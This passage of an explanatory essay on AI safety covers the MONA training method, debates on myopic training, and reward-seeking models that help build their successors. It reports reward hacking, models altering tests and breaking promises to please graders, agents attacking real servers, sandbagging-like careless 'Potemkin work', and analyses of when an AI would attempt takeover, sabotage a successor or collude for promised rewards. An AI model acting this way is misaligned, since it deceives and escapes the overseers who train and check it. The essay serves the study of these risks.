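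Heath attributes this to too little training. The best run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that has barely learned a task may not have learned to hack it either. Heath's overseer also had to learn what hacking looks like, whereas MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognise the hack. The result leaves open whether a learned overseer can be good enough to teach the agent the task without also teaching it to exploit the overseer's mistakes.

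### What the method gives up

MONA lowered the training reward by as much as 0.6 out of a possible 1 in the loan task and by about half the total in Camera Dropbox. This was an improvement, because the designers did not want the agents to earn the reward that was lost. Losing reward is a real drawback when the reward is accurate and the agent could have found a good strategy that its overseer does not understand.

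*MONA* gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which in 2016 played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first thought was a blunder. An overseer might have given that move low approval. Filan was less sure, since commentators took the move seriously once they had seen it. He suggested training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur to see how far it could surpass its overseer. Lindner liked the idea, but nobody had done such an experiment.

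If the approval is the exact future value of each action under the best possible policy, MONA finds that policy. If it is the exact value of letting some expert take over after the action, MONA does at least as well as the expert, so it can improve on imitation. Both theoretical results assume perfect training and an overseer who never misjudges these values.

Developers can also let the agent plan M steps ahead and use approval only for what comes after. A longer horizon usually brings a higher return, but not always. *MONA* describes a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead collects 91, the highest possible total, and one that looks two steps ahead collects −91. This would happen if one path gave rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the other gave −1, 10 and −100. The agent that looks one step ahead compares 1 with −1 and takes the first path. The agent that looks two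 steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and takes the second. An agent that looks all three steps ahead takes the first path again.

The researchers state that MONA offers no guarantee, even with perfect optimisation, because an agent can still stumble into a multi-step hack. They think stumbling into a hack is much less dangerous than training an agent to look for hacks. *MONA three month later* acknowledges that MONA also does not directly address the gap between what training rewards and the goals a model learns.

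In January 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA for then-current systems and recommended better monitoring first. They saw MONA as preparation for systems whose hacks people could no longer detect. Ordinary chatbot training already resembles MONA, because people usually rate one response at a time. MONA would differ more from ordinary training for an agent that works alone for long periods. Lindner suggested judging such an agent's approach after an hour of work instead of judging the result after a day.

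### Ngo's objections and the replies

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training has major drawbacks and no clear safety benefit. Suppose an agent sends an email. In ordinary training, a supervisor can wait for the reply before rewarding the agent, and the training algorithm passes the credit back to the email. In myopic training, the supervisor has to judge the email straight away. Ngo thought this would require a supervisor who could foresee every method the agent was supposed to learn. For AlphaGo, someone would have had to understand the advantages of each move before the program could learn it, which he thought would have delayed the program by years or decades.

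He also argued that approval only moves the problem to the supervisor. If M(s, a) is the approval for action a in state s, and s′ is the next state, then ordinary training with the reward

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

has the same optimal behaviour. The subtracted term exactly cancels the discounted value of acting optimally from s′ onward, which leaves M(s, a) as the total value of the action. If the approval reflects distant consequences, an agent may have to reason about those consequences to earn it, just as it would in ordinary training. Ngo concluded that myopic training does not inherently prevent long-term planning.

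Ngo also did not think this training would stop an agent from manipulating its supervisor. In his example, an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor predicts the rest of the book, finds the predicted propaganda persuasive and approves. A supervisor who could not predict the book in such detail would not be persuaded this way, but Ngo doubted that such a supervisor could train an agent to do anything complicated. Someone who approves parts for a rocket months before its launch, for example, also has to predict many details.

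Rohin Shah, later the senior researcher on MONA, agreed that myopic training was unlikely to produce myopic cognition, but argued that mistakes in approval do less damage than mistakes in a reward function. A small mistake in a reward function can make a catastrophic strategy optimal, whereas a person judging single actions would probably disapprove of the steps leading to it. He gave the example of a program that circled endlessly in a boat-racing game to collect points, and said nobody judging its individual turns would have approved them. Ngo answered that a supervisor who noticed the circling could penalise it in ordinary training too.

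Shah replied to the objection about cost that someone has to predict long-term effects anyway, because nobody can wait a century to reward an action. He expected other AI systems to help supervisors, making them more capable than the agent they were training. The agent could then surpass humans without surpassing its supervisor. Both thought their disagreement depended largely on whether people can judge an action other than by estimating its consequences.

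Shah also suggested that a supervisor could watch a whole sequence of actions and then score each one. Ngo warned that an agent whose actions together misled the supervisor would get higher approval for all of them. The later loan experiment supports this warning, because hacking returned when approval depended on results. MONA avoids the problem by not using information about results, so it accepts the drawback that Ngo described.

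When Filan raised the example of the novel, Lindner conceded that manipulation could be optimal under MONA but thought training was unlikely to find it. Training improves an agent through small changes, and an agent that is not already planning to manipulate its overseer gets no extra approval for taking the first steps. Filan then imagined an AI chemist that happens to make something mildly intoxicating. The overseer predicts that they will enjoy it and approves, so training pushes the agent to make it stronger, even though the agent has no long-term plan. Lindner accepted that this could happen if predicted results influenced approval in this way, and said the question was how likely such cases are.

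Ngo's equation and the theorem about ideal approval both imply that a MONA agent in Camera Dropbox would learn to block the camera if its approval for each action equaled that action's exact future value under the flawed reward. The agent behaved well in the experiment because its approval came from an agent that delivered only one box. The safety comes from an overseer who does not value the hack, and the short horizon keeps the later reward from overriding the overseer's judgement.

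### Whether approval would stop a diverging tool

For example, an agent might be able to give up 5 units of reward now to build a program that will later tamper with its reward and bring in an extra 40. With γ = 1, building the program scores 35 under ordinary training. Under MONA, an overseer who sees no use for the program gives it no approval, so building it scores −5 and the agent learns not to. The overseer's ignorance protects against tampering here because the program's only attraction is a benefit that the overseer does not see.

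The overseer's ignorance has the opposite effect when a useful tool diverges late. The warehouse agent with γ = 0.99 built the cheap program, which saves 1 now but loses 1 per step from step 459 onward. Under MONA, the agent's own estimate of those losses no longer affects its choice. Suppose the overseer has a discount factor of 0.999, reads both programs, and sees that the cheap one will start ordering for someone else when a contract ends at step 459. The overseer calculates a discounted loss of 632 and gives the cheap program that much less approval. If the change is hidden in code that the overseer cannot follow, both programs get the same approval, and the agent builds the cheap one because it saves 1.

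| Who judges the late loss | Saving now | Late loss counted | Advantage of the cheap tool | Tool built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, with γ = 0.99 | 1 | 0.992 | 0.008 | Cheap |
| An overseer who foresees the divergence | 1 | 632 | −631 | Reliable |
| An overseer who cannot tell the tools apart | 1 | 0 | 1 | Cheap |

Suspicion helps only if the overseer suspects the cheap program more than the reliable one. An overseer who thought each had a 10% chance of diverging would subtract 63.2 from both, and the cheap one would still be ahead by 1. A difference of only 0.16 percentage points in the probability of divergence would be enough to put the reliable one ahead. MONA therefore suits an overseer who has slight but specific doubts about a tool, and offers little when the overseer can't tell a good tool from a bad one.

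Trying the tools out would help only if the trial reached step 459. Even then, using the result as the approval would reintroduce the incentive that MONA removes, since an agent could earn approval by building a tool that merely performed well in trials. Developers could instead use the trial to decide whether to deploy a tool, without rewarding the agent when the tool passes.

Filan described a harder case, in which the agent creates what he called an opaque optimizer, such as a computer program, a company or a person with instructions. The overseer checks that it has the right objective and correctly predicts that it will succeed, but cannot foresee the methods it will use. Lindner agreed that this is a problem, because approving anything that pursues the right objective amounts to rewarding the outcome in advance. He had no general solution.

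Filan thought the danger was greatest when an overseer knows enough to predict that a plan will have a good result but not enough to see what is wrong with how it comes about. An overseer who knows less doesn't approve the plan, and one who knows more rejects it. Lindner thought this middle case was unlikely without something like a prediction market. It seems fairly common to me for tools, because people regularly choose software or hire contractors for the results they expect without being able to follow how the work gets done.

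An overseer could refuse to approve any new optimizer, but Filan pointed out that it is hard to say what counts as one, since even talking to a friend can set another decision-maker to work. The safest form of approval in *MONA* would exclude many new optimizers, because the overseer approves only steps that they could use to finish the task themselves. It would also exclude most tools whose value lies in doing something the overseer cannot.

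Lindner advises making each step as long as possible without giving the agent time to cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people cannot recover from. However short the step, an agent may need only one to launch a tool that can copy itself or run without its maker. The overseer would then have to foresee, before approving the launch, that the tool would later pursue other goals, because rewards and approval at later steps could change what the agent builds next but would not stop the tool already running.

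## Reward-seeking language models that help build their successors

Language models already do much of the coding, testing and research that goes into later language models. Their work can therefore affect systems that start running long after their own task ends. A model that has learned in training to care only about its score has little reason to plan against those later systems, but also little reason to make sure they turn out well.

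### How much of AI development AI now does

By Anthropic's own count, its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work, and that people were involved in every area. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time.

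Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic derived these figures from internal records, including Slack messages. The company acknowledges a risk in using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports, the company had said that Claude wrote 80% of its code and that human review had become the bottleneck. People who build on a model's work therefore rely on whatever checks they have time for.

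Some outside evidence also comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. Its central estimate, reported in Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, was that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, although staff still used the models mainly as assistants. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of the conclusions in a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). One of them, in his summary, was that AI cannot yet make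 the most important contributions to training on its own.

For now, a model usually builds only parts of its successor, such as the training code or the tests used to decide whether the successor is fit for release.

### What fitness-seekers want and how far ahead they look

*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses the term "fitness-seeker" for any AI that wants to do well by whatever criterion selects its behaviour. The essay contrasts fitness-seekers with schemers, which do well in training only as a means to some long-term goal. A schemer has to keep checking whether doing well still serves that goal. During training it always does, so the check never changes the schemer's behaviour, and the reasoning behind it may gradually disappear, leaving a model that pursues the score for its own sake. The essay does not claim that training is certain to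 produce such models.

Fitness-seekers differ in the kind of success they pursue. A "return-on-the-action" seeker pursues strong reinforcement of its present action. In basic reinforcement learning, this depends on the action's return, the discounted sum of the rewards from that step onward. A "reward-on-the-episode" seeker pursues a high reward for the whole episode, including the part that depends on its other actions. A "deployment influence" seeker aims to be the system that does the work after release, and will give up reward now if that improves its chances.

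| Kind of fitness-seeker | What it wants | Where its concern ends |
|---|---|---|
| Return on the action | Reinforcement of its present action | With the last reward that counts towards that action |
| Reward on the episode | A high reward for the current episode | With the episode's reward |
| Deployment influence | To do the work after release | With the current round of selection, or with the deployment |

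The first two often behave identically. Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of an episode, so without discounting, every action's return equals that reward. Even with several rewards and a γ below 1, the actions need not conflict. Redwood Research points out that the model at each step is willing to leave control to itself at the next step. This follows from the time consistency of geometric discounting.

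A model's actions can conflict with one another if training scores each one separately, as MONA does with its far-sighted approval. The model then has no incentive to choose an action for its effect on the score of a later one. Redwood Research thinks such a model might be safer, because taking over the world in a single action is close to impossible. However, launching a tool that keeps running by itself may take only one action.

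An influence-seeker cares about surviving whatever process selects it, so it looks further ahead than the other two, but usually not decades ahead. Developers could produce one by accident. Suppose they offer a model real control over its own reward inside an isolated system, to see whether it abuses that control. A reward-on-the-episode seeker will accept if it believes the offer, even if it knows that developers may then decide not to release it. An influence-seeker will decline so that it gets released. If developers discard every model that accepts and keep training until one declines, they may be selecting for a longer horizon, much as the outer loop did in the experiments of Krueger and colleagues.

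### Why the size of an episode matters

Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action, so an episode may not match a single conversation. If developers reward a model for writing a program and then separately for admitting its faults, the programming and the confession are separate episodes. If many conversations contribute to one reward, they belong to the same episode.

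Safety depends on how long the model believes its episode to be when it has the power to do damage. A model that gets its reward after building one training environment has little time to take over anything first, while one that regards its entire deployment as a single episode has far more. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* explains how developers might teach a model to treat its deployment as one long task, by training it on its everyday work and scoring each action by its estimated contribution to the success of the whole deployment.

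A longer episode also gives the model more incentive to build good tools. Suppose, for illustration, that the model counts every step of the episode equally and can seize control of its reward by giving up 40 units of it, which raises the reward by 0.4 units at every step. The model also needs a tool. It can save 1 unit by building a worse one that loses 1 unit per step from step 500 onward.

| Length of episode | Net gain from seizing the reward | Late loss it counts | What the model does |
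|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | −20 | 0 | Leaves its reward alone, builds the cheap tool |
| 200 steps | 40 | 0 | Seizes its reward, builds the cheap tool |
| 5,000 steps | 1,960 | 4,500 | Seizes its reward, builds the reliable tool |

The model is unambitious but careless about the tool when episodes last up to 100 steps, and ambitious but careful when they last more than 501. At most lengths in between, it is both ambitious and careless. Developers who gradually lengthen episodes because they want models to do longer tasks would pass through that range.

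### Evidence that models follow the grader

A model that seeks a high score and a model that pursues its developers' goals will act alike whenever the grader, the automated process that scores answers, rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, changed what a model believed about the grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

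To do so they generated thousands of invented documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers, and trained the model on them. In one set the grader prefers some feature f, such as a particular style of code, while another party D prefers the opposite. In a second set, used to train a second copy of the model, the preferences are reversed. If R is the rate at which the model's work shows the feature, the measure is

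$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A large positive gap means the model sides with the grader, G, against the other party. The researchers set the two parties against each other because a simpler version with one party failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style, so it looked like a model whose goal was to obey European law.

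They checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The gaps mostly identified the right party, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tests.

Højmark and colleagues then examined four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more strongly late in the run than early on, while its preferences among users, leadership and European law changed much less. This suggests that training had made the grader specifically, rather than authority in general, more important to the model.

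The most striking result came from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and could then finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The late version broke its promise in 87% of runs when the documents had described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, but in only 9% with those preferences reversed. The early version did so in 40% and 24% of runs, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

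Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency to favour the grader. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks that they learned to pass by altering the tests. On one feature of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points in the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original model. In the model based on Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original.

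Teaching a model good values beforehand may not prevent this. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained versions of a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. They then trained these versions and the original model on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. The original's rate of cheating on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the versions trained on the constitution also learned to cheat. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution did not reduce the cheating. Some effect of the earlier training lasted, since these versions still cheated less than the original on written tasks unlike the coding ones.

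The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short programming problems, which are very unlike months of AI research. They also don't show how far ahead the model plans. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or seeks approval to protect a later aim. A schemer could therefore break its promise as readily as a short-sighted reward-seeker. A new experiment might help tell the two apart by using invented documents about when a grader assigns rewards, as well as what it rewards.

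*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, mentions that Anthropic found signs in Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. The summary treats this as evidence of awareness, which is weaker than evidence that the model acts to please the grader.

### The case for trusting a reward-seeker with this work

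A reward-seeking model writing training code for its successor could hide something in the code that would make the successor loyal to it. A schemer might do this because it has plans for the years in which the successor will be running. A reward-on-the-episode seeker has no reason to try, because it would be taking a risk now for a benefit that arrives after its episode. Redwood Research calls this kind of sabotage "early undermining" and expects little of it from most fitness-seekers. A reward-on-the-episode seeker would also readily expose another copy of itself for a reward, because the copies do not share a goal.

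A reward-seeking model's wants may also be easy to meet. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* describes an AI that wants developers to compute a training update with a reward of 1, but doesn't care whether they apply the update to the model people use. Developers could compute this update after every task in which they did not catch the AI undermining them, with a small bonus for good work so that it kept trying.

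Suppose this payment is worth 99% of the best outcome the AI could get for itself, and the AI thinks there is a probability q that developers will keep their word. If a failed takeover brings it nothing, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success, p, satisfies

$$p > 0.99\,q.$$

With q = 0.9, the AI needs a chance of success above 89%. An AI that expected only 60% of the best outcome from honest work would need a chance just over 60%. The protection weakens if the AI distrusts its developers, since at q = 0.5 a 50% chance is enough. It disappears once the AI is nearly certain to succeed, because taking what it wants is then more reliable than waiting for people to provide it. Redwood Research therefore does not regard these payments as a lasting solution.

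Developers also have to find out a model's preferences. Redwood Research tried its procedure twice on Claude Opus 4.6, which generally denied having any. In one run it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for completing the task, and in the other it rejected both options. The denials might be honest, or the model might have judged that admitting to preferences would look bad.

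Satisfying the wants that are easy to meet can also make matters worse if the model has other wants. In an example from the same essay, an AI's motivation is 90% for things that are easy to provide and 10% for some ambitious goal. Once developers have provided the easy things, the AI's main remaining reason to act is the ambitious goal, although it would still fear losing those things if developers caught it pursuing that goal.

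### Work that passes the checks

An AI with no wish to harm its successor can still do poor work on it. A fitness-seeker tries to do well only in ways that someone might check, so it may produce what Redwood Research calls "Potemkin work", which looks excellent but contains serious faults.

Suppose a model has written a test of whether the next model deceives people. The test has a 30% chance of containing a serious flaw, and a careful search for it would take effort worth 1 unit of reward. The model loses 10 units if reviewers notice a flaw before they assign the reward, and it gives no weight to damage that a faulty test might do next year. If reviewers would notice only 2% of such flaws, a careful search saves the model an expected 0.3 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.06 units, so it does not search. If they would notice half, the search saves 1.5 units, so the model searches. Searching is worthwhile once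 reviewers would notice more than about one flaw in three.

This resembles the discounting agent's choice between a tool that is easy to build and a reliable one. The search is the extra work that reliability requires, and the model gives no weight to losses after the reviewers have finished, so it may decline to do even a little of that work. In both cases, people can change the outcome by penalising the builder for the fault before it causes a loss, provided they can recognise it.

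But the warehouse agent knows when its program will start working for someone else and builds it anyway, whereas the careless model never finds out that its test is faulty. The test also has no goal of its own. It does harm by missing problems, which leads developers who rely on it to release a model they should have held back. That model may well pursue other goals, but nobody decided to build it that way. The careless work may not even result from a short horizon. Redwood Research notes that a model can do poorly on hard-to-check tasks because training gave it too little feedback to learn how to do them well, in which case making it care more about the future would not help.

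Redwood Research expects careless AI work to slow safety research more than capabilities research, because researchers can run an experiment to see whether a model's scores rise, but it is much harder to tell whether a safety argument is sound. Careless work could still do some good by delaying dangerous systems, if people used the extra time to do the safety research themselves. The difficulty of checking some kinds of work is also relevant to METR's review, since the index behind its estimate covers tasks that are easy to verify and so may exaggerate how much the models have improved.

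Khursheed and colleagues mention two incidents from 2026. OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although their reasoning noted that this was out of scope. A Claude model justified continuing to attack real targets by arguing that they were simulated. In both cases, as the paper describes them, models broke rules that they knew, but no tool or agent outlived its maker's task and turned to something else. Redwood Research discusses agents that secretly launch copies of themselves as a danger to prepare for, but does not report a case. The worry that a model will knowingly build something that later diverges therefore rests on the incentives the model would have. Carelessness is a more immediate concern, and Redwood Research already considers careless AI work a substantial risk.

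### Short-term motives that do not last

The case for safety assumes that a model with short-term motives at the start of a deployment will still have them at the end. Redwood Research doubts this, partly because a model may realise that its developers do not train it during deployment, so nothing it does there will earn a reward. It might then carry on as if it were in training or fall back on other motives. It might also start to reflect on what it should want, with unpredictable results.

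An ambitious goal could arise in other ways too. Developers might assign a task so large that the model has to act in many parts of the world to complete it. Or a model might hide a small fault in its work, then hide the cover-up, until it has a lot to lose from discovery. Such a goal could also arise by chance.

Even if an agent rarely acquires an ambitious long-term goal by accident, it becomes likely to happen somewhere when many agents are at work. Suppose 30,000 agents each complete ten tasks a day, and one task in a million leaves an agent with such a goal. The chance of at least one case is about 26% on any given day and 95% over ten days. The one-in-a-million rate is invented, and a single agent with such a goal might achieve nothing. But agents share notes, code and message channels, so one could influence others through them. Redwood Research's example of a chance trait that spread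 is the period when the chatbot Grok often called itself Mecha-Hitler on the social network X.

Long-term goals have an advantage in this kind of contest because an agent with a plan for the next ten years would benefit from recruiting later agents, while an agent that wants only a high reward on its current task has no reason to leave a note urging them to want the same. Similarly, the paperclip maker with a steep discount rate had little reason to give its helpers that rate. A short-term motive may therefore disappear from a group of agents even though none of them wanted to get rid of it.

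Even a very weak long-term motive can affect what a model does. Suppose two versions of some training code would earn a model exactly the same reward, but one would also give the model's successors slightly more freedom. A pure reward-seeker would be indifferent, but a model with just 0.1% of its concern on long-term influence would choose the version that gives its successors more freedom. Redwood Research makes this point about early undermining in general, arguing that many opportunities for it carry almost no risk of a lower reward, so the short-term motive gives the model almost no reason to pass them up. Tests that set a large immediate reward against a long-term aim would not reveal the problem, because the model would choose the reward.

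An influence-seeker's planning horizon may lengthen once it has passed every inspection and is already doing the work. It then has little more to gain soon, so any slight concern for its influence in later years could start to guide what it does.

### Rewards promised by distant parties

Bribing a model also takes few resources if the model is easy to satisfy. Redwood Research describes how a person or another AI seeking power could promise a fitness-seeker a reward for its help. The promise would be believable if whoever made it seemed likely to win, because providing the reward afterwards would take very little.

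Suppose that helping the other party would lower the model's expected reward from its developers by 0.01, but the model sees a 5% chance that this party will win and later assign its action a reward of 1. Helping then raises the model's total expected reward by 0.04. The help might be a small change to a later model's code, which is the sabotage that a reward-seeker was supposed to have no reason to attempt.

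Whether the offer works depends on how the model's horizon is defined. A geometric discounter with γ = 0.99 would value a reward of 1,000,000 that is 1,500 steps away at about 0.28. A delay of years makes no difference to a model that cares only about the reward for its current action or episode, whenever that reward arrives. Redwood Research suggests that fitness-seekers of this sort might in practice behave like schemers, because they may expect a future AI to take over and reward those who helped.

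The other party might not need to contact the model. A model could reason that whoever ends up in power will probably use a few resources to reward the actions that helped them, or to run simulations of the model's present situation in which helpful behaviour earns a reward. Redwood Research calls this plausible but quite uncertain. A similar problem made myopia fail in the button example, where an agent with γ = 0 gave up a guaranteed reward because of its beliefs about where it was and who else was reasoning like it.

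Selfish models might also cooperate with one another by relying on such promises. If many separate actions contribute to a takeover, only the agents taking the last few will control the rewards, and an agent that considers only what its choice causes has no reason to reward those that acted earlier. The earlier agents would foresee this and refuse to help. Each would also prefer to let the others risk discovery. Redwood Research is not much reassured by these obstacles, because once a group of agents controls the reward system, rewarding all those that helped would take so little that even a slight inclination to return a favour might be enough.
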